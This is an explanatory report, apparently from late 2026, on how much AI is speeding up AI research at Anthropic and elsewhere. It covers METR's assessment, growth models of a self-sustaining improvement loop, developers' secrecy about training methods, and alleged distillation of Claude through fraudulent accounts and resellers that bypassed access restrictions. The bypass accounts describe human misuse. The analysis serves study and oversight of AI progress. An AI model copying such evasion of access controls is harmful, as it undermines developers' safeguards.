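Zhipu's threefold gain in throughput and Anthropic's eightfold gain in code apply to particular parts of the work. To estimate how much faster AI itself is improving, it helps to distinguish four quantities. Code produced is the amount of software that staff and agents write. Researcher output is all the useful work a researcher does, including planning and interpreting experiments. Research progress is the rate at which a developer finds better methods. Model capability is what the finished models can do, which also depends on the compute used to train them.

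Automation can speed up individual research tasks much more than it speeds up AI progress overall. If 80% of a researcher's work becomes eight times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/8), or about 3.3 times. However fast that 80% becomes, the overall speed-up can never exceed five times. The faster researchers may also have to wait for chips to run their experiments. If the supply of training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of discovery less than doubles the rate at which models improve.

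### From code to researcher output

METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research Anthropic's staff must be doing if they merge eight times as much code. Every economic model in the analysis gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree.

The answer depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. Suppose coding was originally half of the job, and

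output = √(code × other work)

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Suppose instead that every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and thought. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could do only twice as much thinking, and so could use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is inconsistent with this assumption unless most of the new code does little for research, which is quite possible. One comment on Kwa's note suggests that engineers can now test more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

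### Staff estimates and controlled trials

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, but finds the overall claim plausible.

Such an estimate could be too high because someone whose coding has become four times faster may answer "four" without accounting for meetings. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research explains that a true fourfold gain would make Claude worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Redwood Research thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

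In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that its own research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The best-known evidence for this is a randomized trial. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that experienced programmers, working on projects they knew well, took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119, but they thought it had taken about 80. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. The tools have changed a lot since early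 2025, so the trial is better evidence about people's judgement of their own speed than about today's agents.

METR (2026) reported in February that it had run into problems when it tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from it, so their absence lowers the measured speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The raw results contained some evidence of a speed-up. METR thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it called the data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

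A trial of this kind may now be impossible to run well, because it needs people who are willing to work without AI, and hardly anyone at a frontier developer still works that way. METR next tried to measure acceleration by looking at the models a developer produces rather than its staff's hours.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access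 to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR is funded by donations and accepted no payment from Anthropic, though it did get free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose future access by criticising a company's redactions.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

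The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

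The result depends partly on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, but the newer ones don't rule out a jump followed by a milder acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph this way and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well.

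Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's, although the public version sounded lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in August that the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

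The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. If progress is twice as fast overall, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast if the gains add (1 + 0.8 × 1), or about 1.7 times if they multiply (2^0.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers had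 seen "signs of life".

The reasoning behind the 80% is mostly secret because Anthropic redacted the key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Someone who saw all the evidence might therefore disagree with METR, but the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge.

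A serious rival explanation for Anthropic's speedup is reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Coding agents were far too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025 and has been fairly steady since. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

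METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it disagrees with nostalgebraist about why the faster pace has lasted. Testing nostalgebraist's idea would require Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and on the compute spent in each area. METR saw those figures and still credited AI with most of the current gain, which is some evidence for its view. But the public evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the public evidence of why.

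### Working backwards to researchers

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. Let c be the yearly contribution of compute and s that of methods. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, methods have to contribute 2(c + s) − c, so the rate of research progress rises by a factor of

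2 + c/s

The figure is 2.5 to 3 if compute contributes between 50% and 100% as much as methods. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that

research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows as before, doubling the effort takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times today, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

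| Quantity | Estimate for Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced | 8 times as much per engineer as in 2024 | Lines merged in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Researcher output | About 4 times in March 2026; perhaps 10 times by November | Staff poll; Cotra's inference |
| Research progress | 2 to 3 times as fast | Cotra's inference |
| Model capability | Improving about twice as fast | METR's assessment |

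The tenfold figure is larger than the rise in code, although researcher output should normally rise less than code does. Both figures could be right, because agents improved after the second quarter and also help with work other than coding. But the tenfold figure also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. On that assumption, labour would have to increase 6.3-fold to make research progress 2.5 times as fast, but if labour counted for 70%, it would have to increase only 3.7-fold. The staff's estimate of a 12-fold increase is weak support, because people have estimated such things badly before.

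### When the loop feeds itself

So far, people have done part of the research. Growth models describe what would happen if AI did all of it and the developer got no more chips. "Software" here means everything apart from chips that improves AI models. Better software makes the AIs doing the research better or cheaper, so they can improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Growth models represent the balance between these effects with one number, r, where each 1% increase in the total research done so far makes the software r% better.

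Suppose that doubling the quality of the software also doubles the research that AI can do in a day. Total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for the software to double once more. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the following ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
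| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

Without any new chips, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, and continues but gradually slows if r is below 1. With r at 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than two years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point as researchers ran out of improvements.

Nobody has measured r well for frontier AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes values both above and below 1, the level at which the loop sustains itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength corresponds to r, then r is about 0.1 to 0.2.

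METR's findings moderately changed Davidson's view. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the feedback loop into three steps: better models add research labour, more labour adds research effort, and more effort makes better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a modest rise in the capability index seems to have coincided with a big rise in labour. He raised his estimates of the other two steps only a little. If AI didn't cause the acceleration, the evidence for the first step disappears, but the third step looks stronger, because the same research effort must have led to more progress than expected.

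### Is compute for experiments the limit?

Davidson's second step is the most disputed. An automated researcher can think of a thousand experiments in a morning, but each one still needs chips. How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can stand in for missing compute. Suppose experiment compute stays fixed and the two are equally important to begin with. Three common assumptions give very different results:

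| Labour | Cotra's formula | Labour is a weak substitute | Labour can't substitute at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times the effort | 1.3 times | No gain |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | No gain |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2 times | No gain |

The middle column uses 1/(0.5/labour + 0.5/compute), which has the same form as Amdahl's law and can never exceed 2.

Davidson reads METR's result as ruling out the strictest view, which he has seen some economists endorse. At Anthropic, growth in labour accelerated but growth in compute did not, and progress still roughly doubled. Cotra's estimate that research progress is 2 to 3 times as fast is also hard to reconcile with the middle column. Both arguments assume METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR's confidence about compute also applies only to training, and a developer could have separately increased its compute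 for experiments.

A limit could still appear later. Davidson thinks this was always the most plausible version of the argument. The middle column illustrates why, since a tenfold rise in labour nearly doubles research effort but another tenfold rise adds almost nothing. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them without very large training runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

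Even under Cotra's milder formula, a self-sustaining loop is harder to achieve. When compute is fixed, software that is 1% better adds only about 0.5% to research effort, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. Better software can offset some of this by reducing the compute that experiments need. A method that trains a model equally well with half the compute also lets researchers run twice as many experiments of that kind.

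### Naam's case and the replies

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies, but he doesn't expect runaway acceleration and saw no sign of it. He argues that returns diminish sharply, that developers need exponentially more resources to maintain the present pace, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data.

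He published this in September 2026, six weeks before METR's assessment, which provides the kind of data he wanted. The assessment weakens his point about acceleration, as does a trend that Anthropic describes. The length of task that models can reliably complete used to double every seven months, then began doubling about every four.

His main argument still holds, though. Handing more of the work to AI would speed up research for a while even if r were only 0.2, and progress would later slow down. A single change of pace at Anthropic, followed by a year of fairly steady progress, is compatible with that.

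Cotra points out that if ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. A year at double speed is therefore a sign that the contribution is growing. This doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself, because some of that growth could have come from Anthropic running more agents on more chips. To separate the effect of better models from that of more compute, one would need to know how much research the agents do per unit of compute and how that has changed from model to model.

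Forecasters have drawn different conclusions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, a level reached five months sooner than in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of very rapid progress. They all now expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company will be able to replace its whole human research staff with AI in 2027. In August, the boldest of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Davidson also expects full automation sooner than he did, but thinks that what happens afterwards "still could go either way". Even if r is below 1, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

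## What developers publish and what they keep secret

Better data would settle much of the argument about r, but the public has seen METR's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. Developers similarly describe their general approach to training but withhold the details an outsider would need to repeat it.

### The parts of a training method

A developer can publish any part of its work on a model without publishing the rest. Suppose it wants the model to answer medical questions better. The general idea might be to reward good answers, with another model as the judge. The developer also needs an algorithm such as GRPO, a set of questions, rubrics for grading, and settings such as the number of attempts per question. By the end it also has a list of failed experiments, the weights of the finished model, and perhaps a figure for how much of the work its own models did.

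The table compares two developers that keep their main models closed with two that release weights.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Ai2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General idea | Some | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithm | Older ones, such as AI feedback (2022) | Older ones, such as training on human preferences (2022) | Yes, with formulas | Yes, with code |
| Data | Broad categories | Broad categories | Methods and some quantities | The data itself |
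| Grading criteria | Claude's constitution, but not training rubrics | Its rules for model behaviour, but not training rubrics | The kinds of reward | Yes, for checkable tasks |
| Settings | No | No | Many | Yes |
| Failed experiments | A few, mostly in safety research | Few | A few | Some |
| Weights | No | Not for its main models | Yes | Yes, with versions saved during training |
| Internal-use figures | Claude leads about 26% of AI R&D (August 2026) | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (August 2026) | No comparable figure | No separate figure |

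DeepSeek publishes detailed figures about its training. For R1, it gave the number of questions per training step, attempts per question and total steps. It also described two approaches that had failed: using a model to score each step of the reasoning, and using a tree search like those in programs that play Go. Its report on V4.1-Flash describes the training method in detail, but DeepSeek credits that model's gains mainly to data and environments, which it hasn't released.

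Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 has a similar gap, because its single efficiency figure doesn't show which change is most worth copying.

Anthropic and OpenAI make nearly the opposite choice. Their September 2026 reports contain many figures on how much research their agents do but very little on how they train those agents. A figure like 26% doesn't help anyone build a model, but it may impress customers and investors. OpenAI has also published the criteria doctors wrote for HealthBench, which anyone can use to test a medical model, but not the criteria it uses in training.

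Failed experiments are probably more valuable than their place in the table suggests. About 97% of the changes that Karpathy's agent tried on nanochat didn't help, and someone planning the same search could skip them all if they had a list. But researchers get little credit for publishing such a list, and the people who would find it most useful are often competitors.

### From open papers to embargoes

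In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the share of its training text that came from each source. In 2022 the company explained in detail how it had used human preferences to turn GPT-3 into an assistant. Companies had a practical reason to be so open because, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, they had recruited academics from universities partly by promising that they could keep publishing.

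The success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made this kind of result much more valuable commercially. Semafor reported that leading companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included many test scores but not the model's size, dataset or training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for the omissions.

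Google also tightened its publication rules. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

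These accounts come from unnamed staff, and the rules may have changed since. But the timing of the AlphaEvolve announcement is consistent with the accounts. When Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025, one of the system's discoveries had already been saving computing power in Google's data centres for over a year.

Safety documents have also come late. Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before it published a six-page model card (a summary of a model's abilities and risks). British lawmakers called this a breach of trust and complained that the card lacked detail about outside testing. Google DeepMind defended its conduct, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

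Meta has become more closed. It described Llama 3 in a long and detailed paper in 2024, but Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) points out that the company published no technical report for Llama 4 the next year. In the July 2025 letter describing AI systems improving themselves, Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

Chinese developers have not generally become more secretive. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all published detailed technical reports in 2026 and let people download their models. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max in 2025 only as a hosted service, but it has kept publishing the weights and methods of other Qwen models. None of these companies ever released much of its training data, so they were less open than Meta to begin with.

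By late 2026 the argument had moved on to what other people may publish about a developer. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could release because they worried about trade secrets, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). Google DeepMind employees were challenging contract clauses that place lifelong restrictions on criticizing the company. Google says it doesn't apply the restrictions to former employees and has changed new employees' contracts, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports.

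Some developers have also become more open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American developer returned to releasing open weights in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have published two new kinds of information: figures on internal use and trends in pretraining loss.

### Scores and counts

The most systematic measurement of what developers disclose is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. The questions cover what goes into a model, such as data and compute (34 questions), the model itself (30), and its distribution and use (36). Seven companies wrote reports about their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, using AI agents to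 help find information and checking each item by hand. Companies could then respond to their scores.

Several questions directly concern how models help to build models. They cover where a company's synthetic data came from and what it was for, which model served as a teacher, and how the company divides compute among its teams. None covers rubrics, failed experiments, or the share of development work that models do.

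| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did, and more, except for its policy on keeping and deleting user data and its rewards for people who report flaws.

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, even though all three release weights. The other four companies in the middle group, whose models are closed, therefore averaged about 40. Open weights count for only one point in 100, while more than a third of the points are for information about distribution and use, such as usage policies and incident reports. A researcher who wants to know how to train a model would learn far more from DeepSeek's papers than from those of any of those four companies.

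The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to its 2023 level of 37. The fall is partly due to changes in method, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and scored xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. The earlier rise was also partly due to method, because in 2024 companies could submit information they had never made public.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues list six companies that lost a total of 93 points, 66 of them lost by Meta and Mistral. Changes in the questions could easily explain the losses of 5 points at Anthropic and 6 at Google.

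The index also goes out of date quickly. The models it scored include Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and their developers have all released several generations since.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 came without their training code, while four came with open-source code. In 2020, about as many models came with open-source code as without training code. Developers of several of the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration.

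Selective reporting distorts the public record. The developers with the largest models stopped reporting parameter counts, so although reported counts stayed near one trillion for three years, this doesn't show that models stopped growing. Outsiders can still estimate training compute from the chips a developer uses and how it uses them, and those estimates kept rising.

Even developers who let people download their models usually don't publish the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Mozilla's sample presumably leaves out Olmo, whose training data anyone can download.

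Counting papers is less informative. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies with six universities using 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. A total like this can't show which results a company held back, because a developer could publish more papers every year and still withhold its most important findings.

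### What secrecy protects

The value of a secret depends on how soon rivals would have found it anyway. Let R be the number of months before a rival would have the method working by its own efforts, C the number it needs to get a published method working, and E the length of any embargo. Publishing then costs the developer

R − (E + C)

months of its lead over that rival, or nothing if the result is negative.

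If a rival would need eight months to discover a method but two months to copy it, publishing the method immediately shortens the developer's lead by six months. Publishing after a six-month embargo doesn't shorten it at all. If copying takes seven months because the rival has to build new data and environments, even immediate publication shortens the lead by only one month. Secrecy therefore protects a lead most when a method is hard to find and easy to copy, such as a better choice of settings. Mozilla cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If methods spread about as fast as capabilities do, they would lose most of their competitive value during a six-month delay.

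A developer may help rivals catch up just by announcing that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught its first reasoning model, o1, to reason, but it withheld the algorithm and hid the model's full chains of thought. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, before o1 appeared, so it was already close and may have lacked mainly the news that the approach worked.

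AlphaEvolve is similar, since an open-source system soon rivalled it even though Google DeepMind had kept the code private.

But a published method can be hard to use. Claude Fable 5 fell short of SDPO's results even when it had the text of the paper. The agent worked alone, and a skilled team would probably do better, but the test suggests that C can be large even when a paper describes the algorithm fully.

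Developers have a legal reason as well as a competitive one to keep their data secret, because lists of sources can attract lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A company might therefore prefer not to describe its data even if nothing in it is technically interesting.

### What publication earns

Researchers like to publish, partly because papers help them get their next job. A former Google DeepMind researcher complained that the company now cared more about products than about sharing results for the public good, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was encouraging academics to publish more open research because frontier companies were publishing less.

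The pressure on companies to let researchers publish seems weaker than it was. By Stanford HAI's count, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and universities produced one. Researchers who want to work on the largest models have few employers to choose from, so a company can restrict publication without losing many people.

Improvements made by outsiders are a more solid benefit of publishing. After DeepSeek published GRPO, other groups published improvements to it, which DeepSeek could adopt for free. Competitors benefit too. Zhipu's agent used ideas from DeepSeek's public code to speed up a kernel, and the *K2-Horizon* report cites at least four DeepSeek papers. Publishing therefore appeals most to a company that is behind, or that expects to learn as much from others as they learn from it.

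Openness may also win customers' trust. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives companies that sell mainly to other businesses about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what goes into their models. A bank that buys a model has reason to ask whether the training data could cause legal trouble. However, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which are in this group, are also well behind the frontier, so they have fewer valuable secrets to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell to many businesses, but their scores are much lower.

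A developer can also hurt rivals by giving away what they sell. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so releasing Llama models for free cost it little revenue and made it harder for others to charge high prices. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model trailed the best closed model by three points on a general index and cost 60% as much. In August, DeepSeek overtook Google as the developer receiving the most requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

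To hurt rivals in this way, a developer has to release a model's weights but doesn't need to release its methods, because customers can run the model without knowing how the developer trained it. This may be why so many developers publish weights and keep their data secret.

### Publishing safety and withholding capability

Anthropic described its AI feedback method in full in 2022. In 2026 it also published the weak-to-strong experiment, including the failure at production scale. But it redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment, plausibly to protect a lead over competitors.

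Safety methods are of some use to competitors, so the publications don't fully fit that explanation. AI feedback, for example, also replaced expensive human labels, and DeepSeek used a version of it to make R1 more helpful. Anthropic may have cared less about competition in 2022. It also gains if other companies' models are safer, because an accident at one company could bring public hostility or strict rules for all of them. A reputation for safety is also part of what Anthropic offers customers and employees.

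Published safety research is selective too. Of the papers Strauss and colleagues collected, 1,178 (about 12%) dealt with safety and reliability, and companies increasingly concentrated their research in this area on the stages before release. Research on what happens after release would often require a company to reveal how people use its models and what goes wrong.

### The security argument

Some secrecy serves safety as well as profit. A method that lets agents do more AI research would speed up careless developers and hostile governments as readily as careful developers, and nobody can withdraw it after publication. Publishing a model's weights is riskier still, because anyone who has them can train away its safeguards. The argument for secrecy is strongest for working details, such as environments that teach a model to hack, and weakest for general ideas that many people already know.

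In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Two researchers from Brown University released their own version six months later. OpenAI published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding a frontier model would delay others for longer today, because few groups could afford to reproduce one.

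Secrecy also hides problems from people who might notice or fix them. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which draws on more than two dozen sources, that employees at both companies fear some models are too unsafe to release. Outsiders can't test those models, and developers may already be using them to build the next ones. Stanford HAI says that without training code, outside researchers struggle to reproduce results and check safety claims.

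Security concerns also can't explain much of what developers withhold. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the 13 companies in the index share little or nothing about their environmental impact. A hostile government would gain almost nothing from knowing how much water a training run used or what a company paid the people who labelled its data.

When publishing the details would pose a real danger, a developer can show them to a few outsiders under a confidentiality agreement, as Anthropic did with METR. This keeps the details from rivals and lets someone independent check the company's claims. But if the company also decides what the outsiders may publish, readers have to trust that the redactions don't hide bad news. A second evaluator who could approve or reject each redaction would reduce that problem without making the details public.

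## Training on a competitor's outputs

A developer can keep its data, rubrics and settings secret, but it can't sell a model without letting customers read what the model writes. A rival can get access, save the answers and train its own model on them, which is distillation without the developer's consent.

A rival that wants a better programming model could pay engineers to write 50,000 worked solutions, or it could send 50,000 tasks to the best model on the market and keep the answers that pass its tests. Those answers reflect choices that the model's developer spent money to get right, such as how much to plan before writing code. The rival can also use the model as a grader. Anthropic doesn't publish its training rubrics, but someone with Claude's marks for thousands of essays could probably work out much of what earns a high mark.

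The rival still gets less than a developer gets from distilling its own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from a joint body of large developers, notes that authorized distillation can use the teacher model's internal probabilities. A rival usually sees only text. It also learns little from the answers about the data mixture, the failed experiments or the code that keeps thousands of chips busy, which matter more if it wants to overtake the developer it is copying.

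### What a student learns

A model trained on a competitor's outputs can easily pick up the competitor's style without gaining its knowledge. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, and crowdworkers rated the results about as good as ChatGPT's own. But on tasks unlike the training examples, the training had closed almost none of the gap between the small models and ChatGPT.

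Worked reasoning transfers much better. In early 2025, in an experiment called s1, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems, each with full reasoning written by a Gemini model. The training raised the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when software made it reason for longer. The Gemini model scored 60%. The Qwen model can't have learned much new mathematics from 1,000 examples, so the training probably helped it make better use of what it had already learned.

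DeepSeek's results for R1 and the smaller models it trained on R1's outputs show where students fall short:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Blind guessing would score 25% on the science test. Measured from there, the largest of these students achieved 80% of R1's margin, compared with 91% of R1's score in mathematics. For the 7-billion-parameter student the figures were 52% and 70%. Science questions depend more on facts, which a small model has less room to store. (The two smaller students also started from models specialized in mathematics, but the largest didn't.)

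All these students were trained on the teacher's full reasoning, which many closed models now hide. No public experiment has compared the same frontier-scale model trained with and without a rival's outputs. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distilled models can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. But the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also said they don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities. That fits the results above, although those students were much smaller than today's leading models.

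### What American companies allege

OpenAI began raising concerns about DeepSeek privately soon after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American developers' work. It said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation.

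Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three companies had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers against rubrics to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

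In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September it had accused seven Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives minimum counts for five of them, from which the daily averages follow:

| Accused developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
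|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two companies are MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says that MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company and that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

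Some of the alleged conduct goes well beyond collecting answers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, then saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Someone who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi would have been reading Claude's answers, and Anthropic would have received their data. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. If so, both companies used Claude for much the same work as Anthropic's own researchers do.

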